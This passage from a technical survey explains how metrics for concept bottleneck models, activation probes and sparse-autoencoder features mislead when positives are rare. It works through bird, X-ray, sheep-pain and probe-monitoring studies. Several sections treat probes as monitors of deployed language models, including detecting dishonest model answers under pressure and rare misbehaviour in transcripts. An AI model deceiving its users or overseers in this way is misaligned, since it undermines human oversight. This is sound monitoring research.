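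In one of the two applications, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that concept's value, and f will compute a new grade. Replacing two of the ten predictions with the true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale.

The other application used CUB, which has since become the standard benchmark for these models. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. Their bottleneck models got between 96.6% and 96.9% of the concept predictions right.

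Koh and colleagues removed the rarest concepts from both datasets before training. They dropped 8 of the 18 X-ray concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. That left too few positives to learn from, and including these concepts made the severity grade predictions worse. On CUB, they kept only concepts present in at least 10 of the 200 species. Those choices were reasonable for building a working model, but the reported concept accuracy does not cover the removed concepts.

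### Pooled, per-concept and support-weighted averages

Concept accuracy is usually pooled across images and concepts. Each image-concept pair counts as one decision, and the score is the share of decisions that are correct.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and ten concepts, one present in 50% of the images and the other nine each present in 2%. There are 10,000 decisions, of which 500 + 9 × 20 = 680 are positives. A predictor that always outputs "absent" misses every positive but gets the other 9,320 decisions right, so its pooled accuracy is 93.2%.

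Computing accuracy separately for each concept and then averaging doesn't help. If every concept has a label on every image, the average is identical to the pooled accuracy: (50% + 9 × 98%) / 10 = 93.2%. The type of average only starts to matter with metrics that focus on the positives, such as recall and F1. There are three common types:

- A pooled score, also called a micro average, adds up the true positives, false positives and misses for all concepts and computes the metric once from the totals.
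- A per-concept average, or macro average, computes the metric for each concept and gives every concept the same weight.
- A support-weighted average also computes the metric for each concept, but weights each one by its number of positives, which is called its support.

Support-weighted average recall equals pooled recall, because multiplying each concept's recall by its number of positives gives its number of true positives. Both therefore depend mostly on the common concepts.

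Two hypothetical models show how much the choice matters. The narrow model classifies the common concept perfectly and always predicts "absent" for the other nine. The broad model has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on all ten concepts.

| | Always "absent" | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 93.2% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Pooled recall | 0% | 73.5% | 80% |
| Per-concept recall | 0% | 10% | 80% |
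| Pooled F1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Support-weighted F1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Per-concept F1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The narrow model scores higher on pooled accuracy and pooled F1, the two models tie on support-weighted F1, and the broad model scores clearly higher on both per-concept averages. A paper that reports "F1" without naming the average could therefore make either model look better.

Per-concept averages give a concept with one positive as much weight as a concept with 500, so a single lucky or unlucky prediction on the rare concept can move the average noticeably.

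### Facial pain in sheep

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) report a case in which pooled accuracy made a useful model look worse than no model. They wanted to estimate a sheep's pain from a photograph of its face and explain the estimate in terms a farm worker could check. Veterinary researchers already had a scale for this, which scores ear position, eye closure and nose shape.

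The dataset had 334 images of sheep in no pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain. Annotators marked 1,941 ears, eyes and noses and assigned each to one of eight states, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed". The bottleneck model scores each region against the possible states for that body part and keeps the highest score for each state across the face. A linear layer then predicts the pain level from only those eight numbers.

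In five-fold cross-validation, the model named the right state for 80.1% of regions. A constant predictor that always names the most common state for the body part (flat ears, open eyes and a shallow-U nose) would be right for 86.9%. The results for each state look quite different:

| State | Body part | Examples | Share of that body part | Recall | Recall ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Ear | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
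| Rotated | Ear | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% | 5.8 |
| Flipped | Ear | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% | 8.3 |
| Open | Eye | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| Partly closed | Eye | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% | 4.1 |
| Shallow U | Nose | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% | 0.3 |
| Shallow V | Nose | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% | 3.5 |
| Extended V | Nose | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

The rare states are the ones that indicate pain, and the constant predictor finds none of them. The model found four of the five at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán summarise this with balanced recall, the average recall over the seven states that occur more than once. The model's balanced recall was 0.563. The constant predictor has a recall of 1 on three of the seven states and 0 on the rest, so its balanced recall is 3/7, or 0.429.

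They conclude that the model gave up a little accuracy on the common states in order to detect the rare ones. Their own table suggests a different explanation. Multiplying each recall by its number of examples gives the number of correct answers, which we can add up by body part:

| Body part | Model's accuracy | Constant predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Eyes | 92.0% | 85.8% |
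| Noses | 25.6% | 89.2% |

On ears and eyes, the model was more accurate than the constant predictor and also found many of the rare states. The whole shortfall came from the noses. If the model had answered "shallow U" for every nose, its pooled accuracy would have been 91.0%. Pooled accuracy correctly indicated a problem, but it was misleading about the ears and eyes because it didn't show that the problem was confined to the noses.

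The ratio of recall to base rate also makes the nose predictions look better than they are. Picking one of the three nose states at random would find a third of the shallow-V noses, which is 3.2 times their base rate. The model's ratio of 3.5 is barely better. A model can raise its recall for a rare state just by predicting that state more often, so a high ratio is convincing only if there are few false positives. For the ears, the model made few, misclassifying only 19 of 762 flat ears.

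Among the first twelve test images, the model assigned "extended V" to six of eleven noses, all of which annotators had labelled "shallow U". Extended V is the most severe nose state, yet in the final layer it counted strongly against the sheep being in pain. The model had apparently learned some visual cue that was common in pain-free sheep and mislabelled it "extended V". An explanation based on that concept would mislead a farm worker even when the pain estimate was correct.

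Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the training loss that tied the concepts to the annotations and left the rest of the model unchanged. They measured pain prediction with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, so always answering "no pain" scores zero. Kappa hardly changed, from 0.524 to 0.528, but concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109. The final layer still used only the eight concept scores, but those scores no longer corresponded to the states they were named after, so good label predictions are not evidence that the concepts are right.

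A score of 0.109 is much lower than the score from random guessing among each body part's states, which would be about 0.40. A model that always named the second most common state for each body part would score 0.113, so pooled accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a model with scrambled concepts.

Another variant left out the step that mixes information between regions of the face. Its concept accuracy rose to 0.911, above the constant predictor, while kappa fell to 0.446. This suggests that the original model's low concept accuracy was partly a real defect. Mixing helped the model judge the whole face, but it also added information about other regions to each region's description.

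### The constant predictor on CUB

We need the share of positives among CUB's 112 concepts to work out what a constant predictor would score. It can be estimated from two figures that Koh and colleagues reported for their bottleneck models, an error rate of 0.034 and an average F1 of 0.92. Let TP, FP and FN stand for the shares of all decisions that are true positives, false positives and misses. If the F1 is a pooled score, then

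0.92 = 2TP / (2TP + 0.034)

because FP + FN is the error rate. Solving this gives a TP of about 0.196. The base rate is TP plus the misses, which cannot exceed 0.034, so it lies between about 20% and 23%. Always answering "absent" would therefore be right 77% to 80% of the time, and slightly more often if the predictor could answer "present" for concepts that most species have.

Koh and colleagues also mention an average imbalance of about 1:9. This doesn't translate directly into a base rate of 10% and a constant-predictor score of 90%, because averaging ratios gives extra weight to the rarest concepts. For example, a concept present in 5% of species has a ratio of 1:19 and one present in 50% has a ratio of 1:1. Their average ratio is 1:10, but their average base rate is 27.5%. A constant-predictor score of 77% to 80% fits the reported results better than 90%, because with a base rate of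 10% and an error rate of 0.034, the pooled F1 could not exceed 0.85.

The original bottleneck models scored about 97%, well above that baseline. Koh and colleagues also trained probes on an ordinary bird classifier, and these did much worse, with a concept accuracy of 90.7% and an F1 of 0.77. Rare positives therefore don't explain the high scores on this benchmark, though they do make weaker models harder to judge.

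*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) includes several such models. One could use only 9×9-pixel patches of the image and had a concept accuracy of 76.2%. Another used larger patches, was trained on concepts and species labels together, and had a concept accuracy of 70.6%. Both accuracies are below the constant predictor's estimated accuracy, but the models had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.72, so their concept scores did contain information about the concepts.

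The audit also contains a complete reversal. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested three models on labels that describe individual images. The first was a standard bottleneck model, the second was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and the third computed each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Concept AUROC |
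|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 80.2% | 0.640 |
| Concept embedding | 79.8% | 0.666 |
| Single-patch | 74.8% | 0.702 |

Accuracy ranks the three models in the opposite order from AUROC. The difference between the first two accuracies is tiny, but the single-patch model is clearly last on one metric and first on the other. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold at which a score counts as "present". The single-patch model also used a different network and more tightly cropped images, so the table is better evidence of how the metrics differ than of which design is best.

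### When the labels describe the species

CUB's concept labels also may not match what a photograph shows, a problem unrelated to rare positives. A single crowdworker annotated each photograph, and the annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even if its wings aren't visible.

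A model trained and tested on these labels can predict the concepts without detecting them. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a model that recognises the species can look up that species' concepts and reach 100% concept accuracy. It would also have perfect recall, precision, F1 and AUROC on every concept, so no metric computed from these labels could distinguish it from a model that actually found the black wings, even if every concept had a base rate of 50%.

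The audit found that the species-level labels agreed with the original annotations on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that the crowdworkers were most certain about, around 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%. Some of the disagreement comes from body parts hidden in a photograph, and some from differences within a species, such as between males and females. Some comes from mistakes by the crowdworkers, who occasionally described a bird's belly or tail when only its head was visible.

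The 82% is also an accuracy, so it needs a baseline. Always answering "absent" would agree with the species-level labels on an estimated 77% to 80% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from concepts labeled absent in both sets, and the two sets of labels agree less on concepts that are present than 82% suggests.

A model that described each photograph exactly as its annotator did would score only 82% on the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score much higher only by predicting concepts from cues to the species. When they tested models trained on species-level labels against the annotations of individual images, concept accuracy fell from about 95% to 81% for both the standard bottleneck and the concept embedding model. Annotation mistakes account for some of that drop, so it doesn't directly measure how much the models relied on the species.

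The single-patch model provides more direct evidence, because each of its concept scores comes from a known location in the image. After training on species-level labels, its highest score fell near the correct body part for 80% of the head concepts tested, but only 18% of the body concepts and 1% of the tail concepts. The model often used the head, which is good for identifying species, to predict the colour of the belly. Training on image-level labels raised the figure to 46% for body concepts but only 8% for tail concepts.

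Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant body part and measured how the concept scores changed. In the concept embedding model, the score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and someone inspecting the concept scores would not have seen why.

When concept labels depend on the class, a model can classify accurately even if the concepts are meaningless, because a concept that is positive only on images of one class is practically a label for that class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested an existing method that assigns each concept to certain classes and annotates it only on images of those classes. They replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza". On CUB, the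 resulting model identified species almost as accurately as an ordinary classifier, while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Accuracy dropped substantially when they annotated every concept on every image.

Reporting recall and precision for each concept fixes the distortion caused by pooling, but it doesn't solve the problem with labels like these. Solving that problem requires annotations of individual images, or tests such as blurring that don't depend on the labels.

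### Scoring each concept by AUROC

Human annotations are expensive, so many newer bottleneck models get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three such methods with a standard bottleneck trained on human annotations. They computed the AUROC for each concept and averaged the results. They rejected concept accuracy because it is unsuitable for rare concepts and because some of the methods produce similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

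On CUB, LF-CBM, one of the newer methods, predicted species almost as well as the standard model (F1 of 0.68 versus 0.69). But its average concept AUROC was 0.25, compared with the standard model's 0.91, so its concept scores did not match the concepts they were named after. Another method, VLG-CBM, had a lower species F1 of 0.60 but a much higher concept AUROC of 0.79. The sheep study found the same gap as in LF-CBM between label predictions and concepts when it removed the concept annotations from training.

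An AUROC of 0.25 is odd, however, because a random scorer gets 0.5. A value of 0.25 would mean that the model usually gives higher scores to images without the concept, and reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.75. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to poor annotations by the vision-language models, but annotations unrelated to the concepts should produce values near 0.5. The values would make more sense as AUPRCs, for which a random scorer on CUB would get about 0.2, but the paper describes them as areas under the ROC curve. In either case, LF-CBM's scores could not be used as given, but it is unclear whether they were uninformative or reversed.

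De Santis and colleagues also averaged AUROC over concepts, and they separately reported the average for the worst 10% of concepts, which shows failures that the overall average can hide. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from the classifier itself, and GPT-4.1 names the concepts and annotates images for them. On CUB, the method's average AUROC was 0.90 overall and 0.79 for the worst 10%. A version of VLG-CBM that annotates every concept on every image averaged 0.62 overall and 0.46 for the worst 10%, so its predictions for those concepts were on average no better than chance.

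Those comparisons are hard to interpret because each method predicted its own concepts, as labelled by its own annotator. De Santis and colleagues also chose the images to annotate so that half strongly activated the feature and half did not activate it. That avoids a shortage of positives, but the AUROC then measures performance on selected images and may differ on ordinary ones.

They used balanced accuracy for the final labels rather than the concepts, on a dataset of skin lesions with seven very unequal classes. With several classes, balanced accuracy is the average of each class's recall. When about five concepts explained almost all of each prediction, their method beat LF-CBM by 11.3 percentage points in ordinary accuracy (72.8% against 61.4%) but by only 5.9 points in balanced accuracy (70.1% against 64.3%). About half of the advantage in ordinary accuracy therefore came from the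 weight it gives to common diagnoses.

For GPT-4.1's concept annotations, however, they reported plain accuracy without a base rate. GPT-4.1 matched human annotations on CUB 69.5% of the time when it labelled 25 images at once and 74.0% when it labelled them one at a time. If half of the images showed the concept, a constant predictor would score 50%, well below both figures. If only a tenth did, always answering "absent" would score 90%. The accuracies are still useful for comparing the two ways of presenting images, but they don't show on their own whether the annotations are any good.

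### What a per-concept table should contain

A table with one row per concept avoids most of these problems if it gives the base rate, the number of positives, the recall, the precision and the score of a constant predictor. Here is such a table for the sheep's five pain-indicating states. The study did not report precision, but the number of regions that the model misnamed sets limits on it:

| State | Base rate | Positives | Recall | Precision | Accuracy of always answering "absent" |
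|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye partly closed | 14.2% | 104 | 58.7% | 79% | 85.8% |
| Ear rotated | 9.1% | 80 | 52.5% | at least 50% | 90.9% |
| Ear flipped | 3.9% | 34 | 32.4% | at least 16% | 96.1% |
| Nose shallow V | 10.5% | 35 | 37.1% | at least 5% | 89.5% |
| Nose extended V | 0.3% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The precision for partly closed eyes is exact because eyes have only two states, so every open eye that the model misnamed must be a false positive. The model made 16 such errors and 61 correct detections. Ears and noses have three states, so a misnamed region could have been assigned to either of the other two, and we can calculate only a minimum precision. We therefore can't tell whether the precision for shallow-V noses is closer to 5%, which would be worse than guessing at random, or 50%, which would make the state fairly useful.

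Precision and recall have to appear together, because a model can raise its recall by naming a rare state too often. The base rate is the precision that random guessing would get, so it is the natural baseline for precision. The number of positives shows how much evidence there is. The single extended-V nose can't support any conclusion about recall, and even 34 flipped ears leave a wide margin of error.

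Authors should score the constant predictor with the same metric as the headline result. If they report F1, for example, the baseline is the F1 of always answering "present". They also need to say which constant answer they used if a concept has more than two states or if "present" is the common answer.

Few readers will study every row of a table with 112 concepts, so sorting it by base rate helps show whether performance falls for rare concepts. Authors can also report the average across concepts and the average for the worst tenth. They should state whether the labels describe individual images or whole classes, because with species-level labels, a model could score perfectly on every concept by identifying the species and looking up its labels.

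## Probes for rare properties in model activations

Most language models don't have built-in concepts as concept bottleneck models do, so researchers usually train a probe on a model's activations to find out whether the model represents a property, such as whether an email is spam. The probe doesn't change the model, so it can monitor a deployed model with little extra compute. Many properties of interest appear in only a few texts, and in only a few words of those texts. A property's base rate can therefore be much lower for words than for texts.

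### Training a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token by an activation h, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. A linear probe has one weight for each entry, collected in w, and a constant b. It gives the token a score:

score = w · h + b

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability p. To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts and save the activations from one layer. They adjust w and b to minimise the average loss over these texts, where each positive has a loss of −log p and each negative has a loss of −log(1 − p). A simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives and uses the result as w.

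Labels usually describe whole texts rather than tokens, so some researchers train the probe on one activation per text, often that of the last token, because the model has processed the whole text by then. Others give every token the label of its text, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. If only two tokens of a 200-token text express the concept, the other 198 still get a positive label.

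### From token scores to a decision about a text

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each, and a concept appears in two tokens in each of 100 texts. The base rate is 10% for texts but only 0.1% for tokens. A probe that catches 60% of the positive tokens and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others makes 120 correct detections and about 200 false alarms. Its token accuracy is 99.86%, slightly below the 99.9% it would get by always answering "absent".

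Most users need one decision per text, so they have to combine the token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as taking the last token's score, the mean or the maximum. Users can also average the scores within a sliding window and take the highest average. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token.

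Taking the maximum means flagging a text if any of its tokens scores above the threshold. The base rate of the decision rises from 0.1% to 10%, but every text now has 200 chances to cause a false alarm. If errors on different tokens are independent, a token false positive rate of f gives a text of n tokens a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The example probe flags about 87 of the 100 positive texts and 163 (18%) of the 900 negative ones, so its precision is 35%. Its accuracy on texts is 82%, compared with 90% for always answering "absent". If the texts were 2,000 tokens long instead of 200, it would flag 86% of the negative ones. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for 200-token texts would require a token false positive rate of about 0.005%. The formula usually overestimates the false positive rate for texts because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, but the real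 rate still grows with length. Developers should therefore choose the threshold using the maximum scores of whole texts.

Averaging token scores keeps a single high-scoring token from causing a false alarm as easily, but it dilutes a concept that appears in few tokens. Suppose ordinary token scores are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two concept tokens score 5 on average. They raise the text's mean by only 0.05, while the mean's standard deviation is 0.07. The AUROC is 0.69 for the mean and above 0.99 for the maximum. If the concept instead raised every token's score by 0.2, the AUROC would be 0.98 for the mean and about 0.65 for the maximum.

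How a probe combines tokens can also make its output depend on text length. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mean pooling rescaled the activations according to the length of each claim. Removing that scaling reduced the share of statements that one probe classified as true from 66% to 55% on a dataset of short factual statements.

### Majority baselines and control tasks

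Language researchers used probes well before anyone proposed them as monitors. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) introduced ten probing tasks, in which a classifier predicts a simple linguistic property from a model's representation of a sentence. Probing papers often report a majority baseline, which *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) defines as the score of a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label in the test set.

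A probe can beat the majority baseline and still reveal little about the model, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

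On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A majority baseline depends only on how common each label is, so it could not distinguish these two probes. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, so the baseline was about the same for both tasks.

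Selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity was easier to read from it.

A high control score (accuracy on random labels) does not always come from the probe alone. Activations contain information about which word the model is reading, which makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the model's representations, after its method scored 74% on random tags.

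Selectivity based on accuracy is not much use for rare properties. If a property has base rate π, a control probe that always predicts "absent" has an accuracy of 1 − π, so even a perfect probe has a selectivity of only π against it, or 0.1 percentage points at a base rate of 0.1%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures selectivity in AUROC instead. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's base rate unchanged. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were detecting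 more than position.

### Imbalance in training and imbalance in testing

The share of positives in the test data affects how to interpret a probe's evaluation score, but the share in the training data changes the probe itself. A linear probe trained on 1% positives has a constant b that is lower by about log 99, or 4.6, than after balanced training. With the usual cut-off of p = 0.5, it may flag almost nothing. Because this shift lowers every output equally before the sigmoid, it leaves AUROC unchanged, and lowering the threshold corrects for it. But having few positives also makes the estimate of the weights w less reliable, which changing the threshold can't fix.

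*RadSight* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about medical scans. Its training data had about 4.2 negatives for every positive. The model recognised 96% of negatives but only 30% of positives, and it never gave a positive answer for four of the 18 diseases. On test data with the same mix, its accuracy would be about 84%, slightly above the 81% it would get by always answering "absent". After the researchers balanced the training data, the model recognised 72% of positives.

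Changing the proportion of positives in the test data affects only the metrics that depend on the base rate, not the probe. A paper that reports "performance under class imbalance" should therefore state the proportion of positives in both the training and test sets.

### Training with a handful of positives

Developers who want to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary transcripts but only a few confirmed bad ones. They could keep all the ordinary transcripts as training data, or discard almost all of them to balance the two classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares these options.

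They tested several types of probe on two tasks. In the first, probes read the activations of Gemma-2-9B to identify spam emails, with up to 1,750 negatives for training. In the second, which had 340 negatives, probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its beliefs. The test sets were half positive, and the metrics were AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, neither of which depends on the base rate.

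The table shows how much the scores changed when Tyagi and Heimersheim kept all the negatives instead of balancing the training data. Each number is an average over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
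| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten or fewer positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on both main tasks. With 50 or more, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, but the gain in recall on dishonest answers did not shrink. A developer who looked only at AUROC might wrongly conclude that the extra negatives no longer helped. The researchers also tested the email probes on text messages without retraining them. The benefit did not carry over reliably, and recall fell slightly.

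The extra negatives probably helped the linear probes by representing ordinary activations better. They didn't just bias the probes towards predicting "absent", because the weighted loss gave the two classes equal total weight.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way helped most. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. On average across all 13 types, tripling helped most. Performance tended to get worse when synthetic emails made the set 10 or 20 times as large, possibly because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the synthetic emails were also very similar to one another.

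These results are encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The researchers also kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly, which removes many of the hardest cases.

### When the evidence is in a few tokens

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that the most reliable evidence for a concept is concentrated in a few very high-scoring tokens. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of images with labelled materials and objects, they compared tokens inside a labelled concept with tokens from images that lacked it. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the second group. Yet most images that contained a concept had at least one token above that level.

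They call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators, and their detector reports a concept if an input contains at least one. This is the same as comparing the maximum token score with a threshold. The main comparison used linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with three image datasets and three text datasets. The baselines were the score of a random token, the last token or a special summary token, the mean score, and simply asking the model whether the concept was present. For each concept and each probe-based method, the researchers chose the layer and threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. The F1 scores on the test data were:

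| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Best baseline | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 (asking the model) | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 (mean) | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 (mean) | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 (summary token) | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 (summary token) | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 (summary token) | 0.45 |

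The maximum beat the best baseline by 6 to 14 points. Goldberg and colleagues then varied the threshold and found that F1 usually peaked when only the top 5–10% of concept tokens exceeded it. Lower thresholds caught more concept tokens but produced too many false alarms. For features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), F1 was similar across thresholds, perhaps because training already makes those features sparse.

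The F1 scores are averages weighted by how often each concept occurs, so the rarest concepts affect them least. They are also hard to interpret without base rates, since a classifier that always answers "present" would score 0.10 for a concept that appears in 5% of texts but 0.46 for one that appears in 30%. The comparison between methods is still fair because all the methods used the same test data.

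Later studies have mixed results on whether the maximum is generally best. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which detects false statements in model answers, taking the maximum of each feature over tokens beat taking the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum was worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But those probes were trained only on last tokens, so the result mainly shows that a direction learned at one position may not work at others. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best on one of its three tasks and the maximum on the other two.

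Relying on a few tokens can also cause false alarms. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes that responded strongly to individual words mistook discussions of game strategy for harmful intent. It is safer to choose the pooling rule on validation data that includes such hard negatives.

### Comparing sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes

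SAE features might be good for detecting rare properties, since each feature is supposed to represent one concept and is inactive on most inputs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 binary classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between positives and negatives, and trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression.

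One study tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods improves performance. For each dataset, it selected the method with the best validation AUROC and measured that method's test AUROC, first with only the standard methods and then with SAE probes included. With balanced data and plenty of examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

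The imbalance experiment used 19 base rates between 5% and 95%, with the same base rate in training and testing. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any of them. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the test mix, any effect of the base rate on average AUROC should come from training. F1 would have combined the effects of the training and test base rates. But AUROC doesn't show which method catches more positives at a strict threshold, and most misbehaviour is much rarer than 5%.

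Kantamneni and colleagues nearly reached a different conclusion because of a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens and the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added attention probes, which also read every token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, because much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

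Wu and colleagues tested concept detection in AxBench with 500 concepts and two Gemma models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. The average AUROC was 0.942 for difference-in-means, 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.695 for SAE features chosen by their written descriptions. Choosing the SAE feature with the highest AUROC on the training texts instead raised the average to 0.917, so poor descriptions explain much of the gap. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which means many of the concepts were easy to detect without using the model's activations.

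Wu and colleagues then added 3,600 negatives per concept to the test data, which lowered the base rate from 50% to about 1%, and compared the methods by F1. The training data, and therefore the probes, stayed the same. The order of the methods did not change substantially, although two methods based on principal component analysis got much worse. They set thresholds to maximise F1, so the experiment doesn't show how a threshold chosen on balanced data would perform when positives are rare. The paper describes the text score as the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another.

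Later work has mostly supported the detection results. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) selected a single feature for each label and found that SAE features had a lower average AUROC than coordinates of the original activations in all 18 settings. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs against AxBench on steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations), not on detection.

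*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed the uncertainty about labels by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs in the benchmark reached about 0.88. The probes missed an average of 3.2% of positives, and 2% of their detections were false, yet their accuracy averaged 99.98% and their AUROC averaged 0.9999. Only about 34 features are active in each example, so always answering "absent" would be at least 99.1% accurate even if all 34 were among the 4,096 tested.

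*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also warns that AUROC can overstate how well linear probes generalise to new combinations of features, and calls accuracy a fairer comparison. For rare features, however, relying on accuracy is risky unless the probe's score appears next to that of a constant predictor.

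## Scoring explanations of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out what each feature responds to. They usually ask a language model to write a short explanation, such as "plural nouns", and then score how well it predicts when the feature fires. Most features are inactive on almost all text, so a test on ordinary text would contain hardly any positives. Test designers therefore add active examples, which can make the base rate thousands of times higher than in ordinary text.

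### How a feature gets its explanation

Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the usual method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, using GPT-4 to explain individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return to" and "forced to retreat", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

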